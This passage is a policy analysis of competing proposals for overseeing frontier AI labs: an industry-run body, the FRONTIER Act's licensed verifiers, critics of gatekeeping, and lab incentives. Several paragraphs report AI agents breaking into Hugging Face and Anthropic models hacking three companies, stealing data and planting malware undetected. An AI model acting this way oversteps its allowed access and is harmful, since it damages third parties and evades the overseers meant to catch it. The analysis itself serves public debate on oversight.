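FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen, which he thinks would make supervision easier. SEC commissioners struggle to follow rule changes from many organisations. Bernie Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, could hide among thousands of brokers, but a lab would find it harder to escape notice among a dozen. Thomas accepts that each lab would have unusual political and cultural influence, and he would counter this with strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene.

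That probably makes misconduct easier to find, but punishing it could be harder. FINRA suspended or barred 422 people in 2025 but only five firms. It can punish individuals this way because they need its registration to work as brokers. AI researchers have no such licence to lose, so the body would have to act mainly against companies, each with a seat on its board. FINRA's 3,200 firms share ten seats, and no firm is guaranteed one. If a dozen labs each had a seat, the board would need at least thirteen independent directors to outvote them. Thomas wants a balance between company and independent directors but doesn't specify a majority for either.

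The small number of labs also weakens the case for delegation. The government would need a very large staff to examine thousands of brokers itself, but Khan counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than an industry of private assessors built from scratch. Khan makes this argument against OpenAI's plan, but it also applies to Thomas's.

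Regulators also understand brokers' misconduct better than they understand AI risk. FINRA processes about 885 billion market events on an average day to look for manipulation and other known kinds of wrongdoing. Khan points out that researchers have no agreed way of measuring loss of control over an AI system, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Thomas would reply that this is why Congress should set up a body that can revise its tests quickly, rather than define safe AI in a statute. This is a good argument against detailed legislation, but that body would still lack the measurements, as would a government regulator.

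The lack of knowledge is a more specific problem for the supervising agency. Suppose the Forum uses the fast track to change a benchmark, and the new version is easier to pass. The agency has 60 days to notice, and the people best able to explain the change work for the labs that benefit from it. Judging a proposal takes fewer experts than writing one and running all the tests, and outside researchers could point out the problem during the comment period. But the agency would need its own specialists before the first rules arrived. Thomas would draw on CAISI for them, although CAISI has trouble keeping its staff.

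Critics also accuse FINRA of weak accountability. Thomas mentions complaints that it is not transparent enough, that it has a conflict of interest in spending the fines it collects, and that people it investigates lack protections like the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. He thinks Congress could address all of these complaints in the statute for a new body.

The conflict over fines looks fairly minor. Fines made up less than 5 percent of FINRA's operating revenue in 2025, and FINRA says it can meet its budget without them and does not base pay on them. It may still spend them on its own technology and staff training, so Congress could reasonably send an AI body's fines to the Treasury instead. Secrecy would be a more serious problem in AI, where outsiders have few other ways to learn what a lab has found. Google wants auditors to report confidentially to FARO, and only after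 companies have had a chance to address the findings. Some details about dangerous capabilities should stay secret, but a body that published nothing could hide its own leniency as well as the labs' failures.

### Waiting for Congress

The greatest practical objection is that none of this can begin until Congress acts. Thomas answers that an SRO is the easiest kind of regulation to pass, and he wrote in April that "the political coalition is available." Companies need safety advocates' support to get relief from state laws, and safety advocates can't get enforceable rules if the industry blocks every bill. An SRO would let the industry help write uniform rules and would back those rules with the real penalties safety advocates want.

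By September, a large part of that coalition instead wanted Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards, and to leave states free to go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), published a letter to the Senate making this request, which it had signed with groups including Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The signatories said that tech companies "cannot be allowed to set their own rules", and under Thomas's plan the labs would still write the drafts, even if his agency had the last word on every rule.

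The bills before Congress in December are also closer to the letter than to Thomas's plan. Hashim and colleagues point out that all three rely on a government regulator and none would override stronger state laws. Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats will take over the majority in January. That may improve the chances of some law, though not obviously one that lets labs write the rules, and President Trump could veto any bill that passes.

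Supporters of a statute can at least shorten the delay after it passes. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect late, but the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. Congress could give Thomas's agency the same power while the Forum was still writing its first rules. Thomas doubts that voluntary promises can fill the wait before a vote, because labs abandon them under competitive pressure. He is probably right about promises to delay a profitable release. But sharing incident reports and agreeing on how to test models are much smaller sacrifices for a lab, so labs could do both while Congress decides.

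## The case for overseers that the labs do not govern

When labs agree among themselves on how to test models, they also decide what counts as passing. A loose group of researchers, former officials and campaigners would let labs pay for oversight and require them to give inspectors access, but would not let them write the rules or choose who checks them.

### Why outsiders should check

Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI, working on policy and advising the company on its preparations for human-like AI. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier labs and studies what standards auditors should use, but does not carry out audits itself. Labs already publish test results, and outside specialists help with some of the tests, but nobody forces the labs to run the tests or to report the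 results in a common form. "They kind of write their own rules," Brundage told Kahn (2026) in an interview for *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*.

Better evidence emerged that summer. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found similar incidents from months before. A contractor's mistake had given a test environment internet access, and Anthropic's models had used the connection to hack three other companies. They stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and nobody detected it at the time. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents at either lab if the companies had kept quiet. This slightly overstates the OpenAI case, because Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity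 and could have gone public. Anthropic's incidents support the argument better, since the lab itself had missed them.

Brundage expects large customers, insurers and investors to start demanding audits. He also thinks a lab that goes public without auditors could face shareholder lawsuits if a safety failure later hurt its share price. So far, political pressure has had more effect than any of these. The companies that must hire auditors by the end of December are doing so because they agreed to White House deadlines.

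### Keeping industry money away from the rules

Someone has to write the standard that auditors apply. Soon after Hassabis published his plan in July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, published a response by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Nguyen had been chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi chief AI advisor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They accept that a body modeled on FINRA could work, but they don't trust the make-up of its board to keep it independent. Even where public members outnumber industry members, as at FINRA, the public members can acquire new interests over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities.

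They would instead split the work into three parts with separate organisations and budgets. The first would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", and "no dollar generated by an AI company" could influence it. The second would provide shared testing equipment and software so that different evaluators' results were comparable, and labs would pay for it through an engineering body such as MLCommons. In the third, institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, could do so alongside the Center for Democracy & Technology, which specialises in civil and political rights.

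This arrangement directs the labs' money to shared equipment, which is probably the largest expense, and keeps it out of writing specifications, where it could do the most damage. Writing specifications mainly takes experts' time, so neutral funders could plausibly afford it, though Nguyen and colleagues do not name any. Taken literally, their ban would rule out even a compulsory levy on labs, which seems stricter than necessary because a lab can't threaten to withhold a tax. Shared equipment also needs closer oversight than they suggest, because whoever builds the testing tools affects what evaluators can measure, and the proposal would have labs lend engineers to build them.

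Nguyen and colleagues' proposal on access is more original. At present a lab gives evaluators access at its own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time, so a lab that dislikes a report can decline to invite its writers back. Nguyen and colleagues would put several years of funding and access in the same agreement, including access to models the lab has not deployed, so that "neither can be quietly withdrawn". A lab could still withdraw, but it would have to break the whole agreement, and people would notice. The agreement cannot, however, make a lab sign it.

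An organisation with early access to every lab's models would also be a prime target for spies. The proposal therefore calls for deciding before the first test which results evaluators publish, which they share only with the lab, and which the government classifies. A small group with security clearance could tell test designers about current threats without writing the tests. Allied governments and public interest groups would have seats from the beginning, partly because officials in Brussels or Tokyo would be reluctant to accept the verdicts of a body that American companies fund.

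### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would separate labs by law from the organisations that check them. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July with two more sponsors from each party. As introduced, the bill would have an Under Secretary of Commerce license independent verification organisations (IVOs). An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications and how its methods would keep up with new models. It would also have to report its sources of funding and audit its own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. Later regulations would settle the details, such as whether someone who has just left a lab could inspect it.

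Taking part would be compulsory, but the checks would depend on a lab's size. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it was following that framework. The auditor and the lab could have no financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. A lab with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need an IVO to judge whether the framework and the lab's practices were good enough. The IVO's review is more important than the audit because a lab could pass the audit by fully following a weak framework.

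The IVO could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, and its work would cover models the lab used only internally. At least every six months it would send a report to the lab and the Under Secretary at the same time, so that the lab could not soften it first. The lab would then have 14 days to explain what it would fix, and the IVO another seven to say whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab would have to publish a redacted copy. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an accident.

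An IVO could not block a model. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Less urgent failures would have weaker consequences. A lab that shut out its IVO or ignored a deadline could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation. Google's parent company takes in $1 million of revenue in less than two minutes. The bill also allows a court to order compliance, which would worry Google more. But the bill's section on IVOs sets no fine for a lab that honestly reports that it will not follow a recommendation, though regulations might fill this gap. ARI objected that the bill lets the company that wants to sell a dangerous model make the initial decision to release it.

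The bill was still a long way from becoming law in December. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). By 4 December there was a revised FRONTIER Act, which Hashim and colleagues describe as the least prescriptive of the three frontier bills. The MONITOR Act would go furthest, by requiring government approval before each release of an advanced model. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

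### Competing verifiers and the credit-rating problem

The idea of a market in verification comes largely from Fathom, a nonprofit that takes no money from corporations. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government decides what outcomes AI systems must achieve, and licensed organisations compete to check whether they do. Fathom thinks government is too slow to do the checking and companies can't be trusted to check their own systems. In its model, companies would opt in to earn a trusted label and a clearer legal position. But Fathom (2026) also welcomed the FRONTIER Act, which would make verification mandatory for the largest labs.

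Freedman is Fathom's chief executive, and Hadfield studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. They argue that guaranteed demand would turn verification into a profession. It would attract engineers, security researchers and auditors, and eventually insurers, who currently have no trusted outside assessment to use in pricing catastrophic risk. Several verifiers would probably also try different tests, which is useful while nobody is sure which tests work.

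The problem with IVOs is that they would compete for the labs' business. The FRONTIER Act requires a lab to "retain" an IVO rather than having the government assign one, so a lab could look for the least demanding verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into securities paid credit-rating agencies to rate them, and a bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Nguyen and colleagues call this the closest analogy to companies funding their own evaluators. They raise it against an industry-funded regulator, but it fits a market of IVOs better, because a single body such as SAFA may be too friendly to its funders but has no competitor offering them an easier test.

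With so few frontier labs, losing one client could cost an IVO a large part of its income. A lenient IVO might also be harder to catch than a lenient rating agency. The bill's standard is loose, since it treats catastrophic risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. And a bad rating usually comes to light when enough borrowers stop paying, whereas a model with a one percent chance of causing a disaster will most likely cause none, and the IVO that approved it will seem to have been right.

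The bill does require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and seen the lab ignore it. But victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Some protection from lawsuits may be necessary to persuade anyone to take on the work, given how large the claims could be, but it removes a reason for IVOs to be careful when their clients may prefer them not to be.

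ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* deals with the problem more thoroughly. Labs would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers. The regulator would limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one lab, and verifiers would have to rotate. Once the market matured, each lab would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would choose another, and a marked difference between their findings would trigger a review. This last rule seems the most useful, because a lab would gain little from picking a lenient verifier if a stricter one would examine the same risk. ARI would also deny verifiers immunity once the public depended mainly on their work.

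### Starting with government examiners

ARI does not think verifiers can do the job yet, because "no healthy IVO market exists today". At first, government employees would carry out every examination. One team would test models, and another would continuously supervise the labs' safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. Private verifiers would join later, one type of risk at a time, once the government certified that there were enough of them. The system would still work if the market never developed. The government would always do some examinations itself, and it alone would decide whether a lab's framework was adequate.

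In June, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and took the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his example of a regulator. Under his proposal, models above a threshold of computing power would have to undergo outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He left open whether the testers would work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that presented an unacceptable risk. To guard against political favouritism, Amodei would limit this power to those four risks and add protections against arbitrary decisions.

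He had previously supported laws that mainly required labs to disclose their safety practices, because he feared that earlier rules would miss the real dangers. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how much a model could do in cybersecurity. Yet by September, Anthropic was helping to plan SAFA. Wanting a public regulator is consistent with building a private one while no public one exists, but the head of one of SAFA's founders has still asked for something considerably stronger than SAFA.

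### What an independent body needs on its first day

An overseer that gives labs no vote still needs experts, computers and models to test. Freedman and Hadfield accept that most expertise in frontier safety is inside the labs. Kahn adds that few people have both the technical and the governance knowledge that auditing requires, and that labs often hire them away with better offers. If an independent body has to borrow staff and equipment from the companies it inspects, it may start out nearly as dependent on them as SAFA.

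Freedman and Hadfield reply that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the larger security and audit firms already have much of the necessary skill, and lack only a system that requires and rewards its use. Brundage suggests mixed teams, perhaps made up of an auditor, a security tester, someone from a safety nonprofit and an academic. Such a team could probably tell whether a lab was following its own procedures. It might have more trouble judging whether a new kind of model was deceiving its testers, but the lab's own researchers may not know either.

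ARI expects a shortage of examiners before a shortage of skill, and suggests that the government use the special pay and hiring powers of a national laboratory. That would help, but CAISI lost its first choice of director, who had once worked for Anthropic, for reasons other than pay. If experience at a lab disqualifies people, the government will have trouble finding anyone who knows how labs work. Nguyen and colleagues would pay for students' training in return for public service, and write conflict-of-interest rules to stop evaluators from treating the job as a route into a lab. Both are sensible, but neither will produce many experienced evaluators by next year. Even the FAA lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do some of its certification work.

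The bill's timetable reflects the shortage. A very large lab would not have to retain an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one able to take on a client. If no organisation was independent and competent enough to get a licence, the requirement would never take effect, though the simpler annual audits would still begin. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress each year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

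Computing power is easier to provide than access to the models, because labs can pay for machines that somebody else controls. A law can compel access, and the FRONTIER Act would also make an IVO record any important limits on what it could see. Without a law, an independent body needs the labs' consent, just as SAFA does. Probably the best argument for letting labs found the body is that they may consent more readily to one they helped design.

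But labs do sometimes give access to people they have no power over. METR investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in, and in September Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Neither lab required a seat on the evaluators' boards first. The public has no assurance that such access would continue after an embarrassing report, but multi-year agreements of the kind Nguyen and colleagues propose could provide some before Congress acts.

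### Founding without governing

Nguyen and colleagues have little objection to labs helping to found an overseer. They think industry can fund and staff most of what is missing, but can't act as the neutral convener. In their plan, a defence research institution, a civil society group, benchmark engineers and measurement scientists would draft the design with the labs and the government. Freedman and Hadfield are less accommodating, and prefer verifiers outside the labs to any body the industry runs. Under ARI's and Amodei's plans, Congress would found the overseer. ARI still wants the labs' technical advice on standards, but insists that "input is different from authorship".

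All of them object more to the powers labs would keep after founding an overseer than to the labs' involvement in founding it. On that view, SAFA's founders have chosen the wrong tasks for it. They want SAFA to write rules for reporting incidents and decide who is qualified to audit a lab, but those are the decisions an overseer most needs to make independently of its founders. They have not settled whether SAFA will run tests, although their money and machines would be most useful there. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could change this without waiting for a law by paying for shared test equipment and signing multi-year access agreements, while leaving the specifications and the approval of auditors to people they do not appoint.

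## The case against a gatekeeper built by the leading labs

David Sacks would object even to an overseer that the labs did not govern. In August 2026 he called any regulatory agency for AI "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences. He wrote that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that Sacks was answering Amodei, whom he accuses of using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

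Sacks made those remarks about a government agency, and in July he had preferred Hassabis's industry body to such an agency. But he seems to distrust any body that might acquire legal force. In May the White House prepared an executive order that, according to Semafor, would have created some oversight of powerful new models but no licensing regime. The night before Trump was due to sign it, Sacks began to warn that its voluntary reviews could one day become mandatory, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trumps AI order*. Trump put off signing. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the main reason was Trump's own dislike of regulation and added that Sacks "hated" the order.

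Hassabis wants voluntary tests first and a legal requirement later. Publishing a date for the requirement would reassure Bengio, but it would give Sacks a reason to fight the voluntary tests. However, Constantin (2026) writes in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that every binding AI review proposed in Washington had ended up voluntary.

The length of the queue Sacks warns of depends on how many models need testing. Five or so frontier labs, each with a few major releases a year, would not create a long queue unless the testers were badly short of staff. His point about China is harder to dismiss. Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labelling and AI-generated content, but such rules don't delay a model's release. Still, a review of at most 30 days would delay each American model by no more than a month. Sacks's argument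 is stronger against the coordinated slowdown that Hassabis also wants the body to be able to arrange.

### Leaving safety to each lab

Mark Zuckerberg thinks each lab already has enough reason to be careful. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", he wrote on X on 15 September. He added that labs face "significant liability" for harm. He also said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months over safety and security without asking other companies to do the same (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He later told the journalist Joanna Stern that labs did not need "some kind of industry-wide coordination" (quoted in Yildirim, *Zuckerberg Is Feeling Himself, Rejects Calls for Cooperation on Safety*, 2026).

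Jensen Huang made a similar case at a Salesforce conference. He said a company that finds a product unsafe should pause and fix it, but otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He saw no need for new laws or an industry-wide slowdown (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Neither man mentioned SAFA in these remarks, but Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump in private against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

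The delay to Muse is fair evidence that a company will hold back a product its customers might distrust. But customers mainly punish faults that hurt them. Hugging Face was a bystander when OpenAI's agents broke into it. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon is doing what its user asked. Liability does little to deter such harms if a lab expects to be bankrupt after a catastrophe. Huang also has an interest in the labs moving fast, since Nvidia sells them chips.

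Zuckerberg seems to mind talking to rivals much less than needing their approval. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea for the accord AI companies made with the White House on 29 September came from a conversation he had. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, which is already a form of industry-wide coordination. Ro Khanna (2026), who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, complained that Zuckerberg had drafted a pledge with no penalties and no timeline. The White House has since supplied some deadlines, but nobody outside a company can use the accord to stop a release.

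### How a costly rule can profit the firm that pays for it

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a firm can gain from a rule that increases its own costs if the rule burdens its rivals more. Their argument is a more exact version of the suspicion about Anthropic's motives.

In their model, one dominant firm competes with many small ones. When the small firms' costs go up, they supply less at any given price, which leaves more customers for the dominant firm. The rule makes the dominant firm more profitable whenever the price at which it can sell its original output rises by more than its average cost. A firm that cuts prices to drive out competitors has to lose money first, but the dominant firm can profit immediately, even if its rivals stay in business.

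Suppose an oversight body requires a $50 million test before each major release. One test would take 0.25 percent of annual revenue at a lab earning $20 billion and 10 percent at a lab earning $500 million. If each lab released four models a year, those shares would rise to 1 percent and 40 percent. The larger lab could recover the cost of one test by raising prices 0.25 percent, if it lost no sales. It could also recover the cost by winning customers from the smaller lab. If it kept half of each extra dollar as profit, it would need $100 million in new sales, a fifth of the smaller lab's revenue. The cost would matter even less to Anthropic, which was reportedly earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year in August. At that rate, it would take in $50 million in less than seven hours.

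Unlike a tax on each use of a model, a fee for each release does not raise the cost of serving one more customer, so the smaller lab may not raise its prices at all. It is more likely to release fewer models, and the fee may deter some people from starting labs. The larger lab gains only if the fee has effects like these.

The example also does not show what the founders want, because a lab could propose the same test out of sincere belief in it or to burden a competitor. It makes more sense to look at who pays. If the two labs' tests cost $100 million in total and the labs split the bill in proportion to revenue, the smaller lab would pay about $2.4 million. FINRA already bases part of its fees on revenue, so SAFA would not have to invent the method.

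A voluntary body cannot charge a company that stays out. The danger arises if others, such as a large customer, an insurer or Congress, make the body's approval necessary. For instance, if buyers came to trust only SAFA-approved auditors, a lab outside SAFA might have to pay for checks against standards its competitors wrote. Antitrust law places some limits on such exclusion.

### What open-weight developers stand to lose

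For developers who publish their models' weights, the content of a test may matter more than its price. If a closed model gives dangerous answers, its developer can add filters and watch for suspicious users. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its filters and run it unobserved. If the body tested models with their safeguards on and then checked whether users could remove them, it could approve a closed model and reject an open one with the same abilities. Closed labs would benefit, because free models limit what they can charge.

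There is also a good safety reason to treat open and closed models differently, since nobody can recall published weights. British MPs raised this concern in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which has a section on stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. A strict rule for open models could therefore be sensible and still profit the labs that wrote it. The founders could make such a rule more credible by also testing their own models with the safeguards off, since anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards too.

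Some people in the industry also fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry and make it hard for open-source developers to help set standards, according to 李. Hassabis's proposal at least gave open-source developers representatives on the board. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open weights while dealing with their particular risks, but he has not shown that his fellow founders would agree on what those rules should be.

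The Hugging Face break-in shows what such models are for. The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to repel the attack, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). Closed labs could solve part of this problem by giving verified defenders fewer restrictions. But the incident also strengthens Sacks's point about China. An American gatekeeper could delay an American open-weight model, but it could not take a Chinese one away from people who had already downloaded it.

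### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, six days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. The alliance builds and shares open tools so that people defending computer systems have capable AI they can control themselves. Its founders included Cisco, Cloudflare, Databricks, Hugging Face, IBM, Salesforce and Thinking Machines Lab. By 4 August it had more than 120 members, among them BlackRock and Visa, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Members have also contributed code, including Microsoft's PyRIT, a toolkit for identifying risks in AI systems.

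The alliance's proposed guidelines are called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, and are separate from the SAFE AI Act. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, and the Linux Foundation published the draft for comment. An organisation could confidentially report a security incident, a misbehaving agent or a near miss. The alliance would analyse the report, notify anyone affected, look for failures that recurred among its members and base its recommendations on those incidents.

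SAFA's planners also want to write rules for reporting incidents, so the two groups would overlap. The alliance's version would be easier on small developers, because nobody would need permission to release a model. But the alliance would usually learn of a danger only after something had gone wrong, and only if someone chose to report it. Separate systems could also split the evidence about an incident. In the July incident, OpenAI knew what its agents had been told to do, and Hugging Face knew what they had done to its servers. Under the current plans, each company might report to a different organisation.

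The alliance's rapid growth suggests that many companies want open security tools, but it doesn't show that they all oppose a body like SAFA. Microsoft, for example, also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. The alliance also has commercial motives, since organisations that run open models on their own machines are potential customers for Nvidia's chips.

### Where exemptions help

Supporters of a gatekeeper reply that most developers would never encounter it. Hassabis would exempt models below a capability threshold. Amodei says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while helping smaller competitors, often by exempting firms with low revenue or little spending on training. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach. The lab with $500 million in revenue would not need a $50 million test. The smallest lab subject to the act's most demanding reviews would be spending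 an average of about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the test would add only 1.5 percent.

This is a good reply as long as only a few very large companies can build the models in question. But a dangerous capability is still dangerous when it becomes cheap. Suppose the body sets its threshold at the first model that can give serious help to someone designing a pathogen. Two years later, dozens of small companies may be able to build such a model. If the body keeps the threshold, all of them will need testing, and the queue Sacks describes may form. If it raises the threshold, it will exempt models it once considered dangerous. Cheap, standard tests for risks that researchers already understand would make this choice easier, and the body could save its expensive investigations for new risks.

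Supporters can also point out that building a frontier model from scratch with thousands of chips costs far more than testing it, but training can be cheap. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. A $50 million test would have cost about nine times as much.

The comparison is even worse for people who modify an open-weight model, because modifying one can cost very little. Read literally, Hassabis's definition of a frontier lab could include a university group that adapted a model somebody else trained. The founders could exempt changes unlikely to add dangerous abilities, but they would have to write that exemption into the rules.

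Besides the expense, a newcomer might have to show an unreleased model to a body founded by its largest competitors, and wait for the result while they continued selling theirs. Kahn accepts that large restaurant chains find health rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but notes that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. That is a reasonable defence of safety rules in general, but it does not address this objection, because the largest chains did not found the health department.

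### Bodies that answer public alarm

Some sceptics, whose worry is nearly the opposite of Sacks's, expect a new body to respond to public alarm but change very little. The person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum similarly doubted that another organisation would help. In the ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, AI companies produced the Open Secure AI Alliance, the plan for SAFA and the White House accord. None of the three has a reported penalty for labs that ignore it.

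The timing alone is weak evidence, because people also build useful institutions after a crisis, as the United States did when it created the SEC after the crash of 1929. It would be stronger evidence if the founders lost interest once public attention moved elsewhere. The lack of public news about SAFA since September could mean that they have, or that the three companies are arguing over a charter in private.

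Sacks and these sceptics could both be partly right. SAFA's tests might be so easy that they don't delay its founders' models, yet customers or lawmakers might still come to require other developers to get its approval. Smaller labs would then pay for a certificate that was weak evidence of safety.

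## Why a lab would join, stay or defect

The four positions rest partly on different guesses about what labs do when a rule costs them money. Hassabis expects them to volunteer, while Thomas expects competition to weaken any voluntary arrangement.

A lab first decides whether to join an oversight body. Later, when a rule gets in the way of a release, it decides whether to obey. A lab can join for the label and then cheat, so a long list of members is weak evidence of compliance.

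### An example with four labs

Suppose there are four labs of equal size. Membership costs a lab 3, because it has to pay for tests and sometimes delay a model. Each lab that joins also makes an accident less likely. This is worth 1 to every lab, member or not, because an accident at one lab can lead to public anger and government orders against all of them.

If all four labs join, each receives 4, gives up 3 and ends up 1 ahead. But joining adds only 1 to a lab's own benefits and requires it to give up 3, so it loses 2 by joining, whatever the others do. If the other three have joined, it can stay out and receive a benefit of 3 without giving up anything. So if each lab decides for itself, none joins, although all four would gain if they all did.

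Now suppose members also get something worth 2.5 that outsiders can't have. A lab then gains 3.5 and loses 3 by joining, so it comes out ahead even if it joins alone.

| Other labs that have joined | Stay out | Join | Join, with a members-only benefit of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |

The extra benefit can be smaller than the cost of membership, because the lab already gets 1 back from its own good behaviour. Here, anything above 2 is enough. The founders of a real body therefore need something valuable they can withhold from labs that stay out.

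### What members could get

The founders could share the cost of testing without asking anyone outside the group. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint safety testing and pooled resources among the ways labs could reduce catastrophic risk together, but warns that fear of antitrust law may deter them. If four labs would each have spent $50 million developing the same test, they could develop it once for $12.5 million each. Only labs that already meant to run the test would save money, so sharing costs mostly attracts the labs that need the least persuading.

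Members could also share information about attacks and near misses. Information sharing is already one of the Frontier Model Forum's three core mandates. But it is an awkward reward for joining, because withholding a warning from outsiders leaves them and their users exposed to a danger that members know about. A body meant to improve safety should probably share the most urgent warnings with non-members too.

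Good standing with regulators could be worth far more. Anthropic went two and a half weeks without the models that the US government froze in June. If those models had brought in only a tenth of its revenue, at the annual rate of $65 billion reported in August, the company would have lost about $310 million in sales, enough to pay for six $50 million tests. A lab would join almost any body that reliably spared it such an episode. But no official has publicly promised SAFA's members gentler treatment, and the founders cannot promise it themselves.

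Legal protection also depends on government. Thomas describes a "private governance" proposal in which firms that join a certified body receive a liability shield. If one member's safety lapse causes the body to lose its certificate, every member loses the shield, so each has a reason to keep careless firms out. Labs have growing reason to want this protection. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, as Duball reported. But a shield also reduces what firms pay for being careless. It would be safer for courts to treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, without giving immunity, although labs would value that less. A lab expects a true catastrophe to bankrupt it anyway, so either kind of protection would influence it mainly through the prospect of smaller accidents.

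Governments and large companies could agree to buy only from members. A president could probably do some of this through federal purchasing rules, without Congress. The restriction would matter a great deal to a lab that sells mainly to governments and banks, but much less to one that earns its money from advertising or uses its best models internally.

Insurance looks like the weakest incentive. If a lab bought $500 million of cover at a 2 percent premium, a 20 percent discount for members would save it $2 million a year, far less than the cost of a $50 million test.

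The remaining incentive is a say in the rules. SAFA's founders can offer this immediately, and it could be valuable if Congress or large customers later adopt those rules. It matters less to a company with other routes to influence. Zuckerberg, for example, helped shape the White House accord without belonging to SAFA. Influence over the rules is also an odd reward for obeying them, because a lab that values it highly may be planning to make them easier.

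The founders can offer enough to attract labs that already want to be careful. The government controls most of what might win over a reluctant lab. A valuable membership can also attract careless firms that want only the label, as happened in the chemical industry.

### Waiting until enough labs have signed

The labs can solve the four-lab problem more easily by agreeing that membership takes effect only once all four have signed. A lab that refuses then stops the whole agreement, so it gets nothing instead of a benefit of 3 at the others' expense. Since signing gives it a benefit of 1, it signs.

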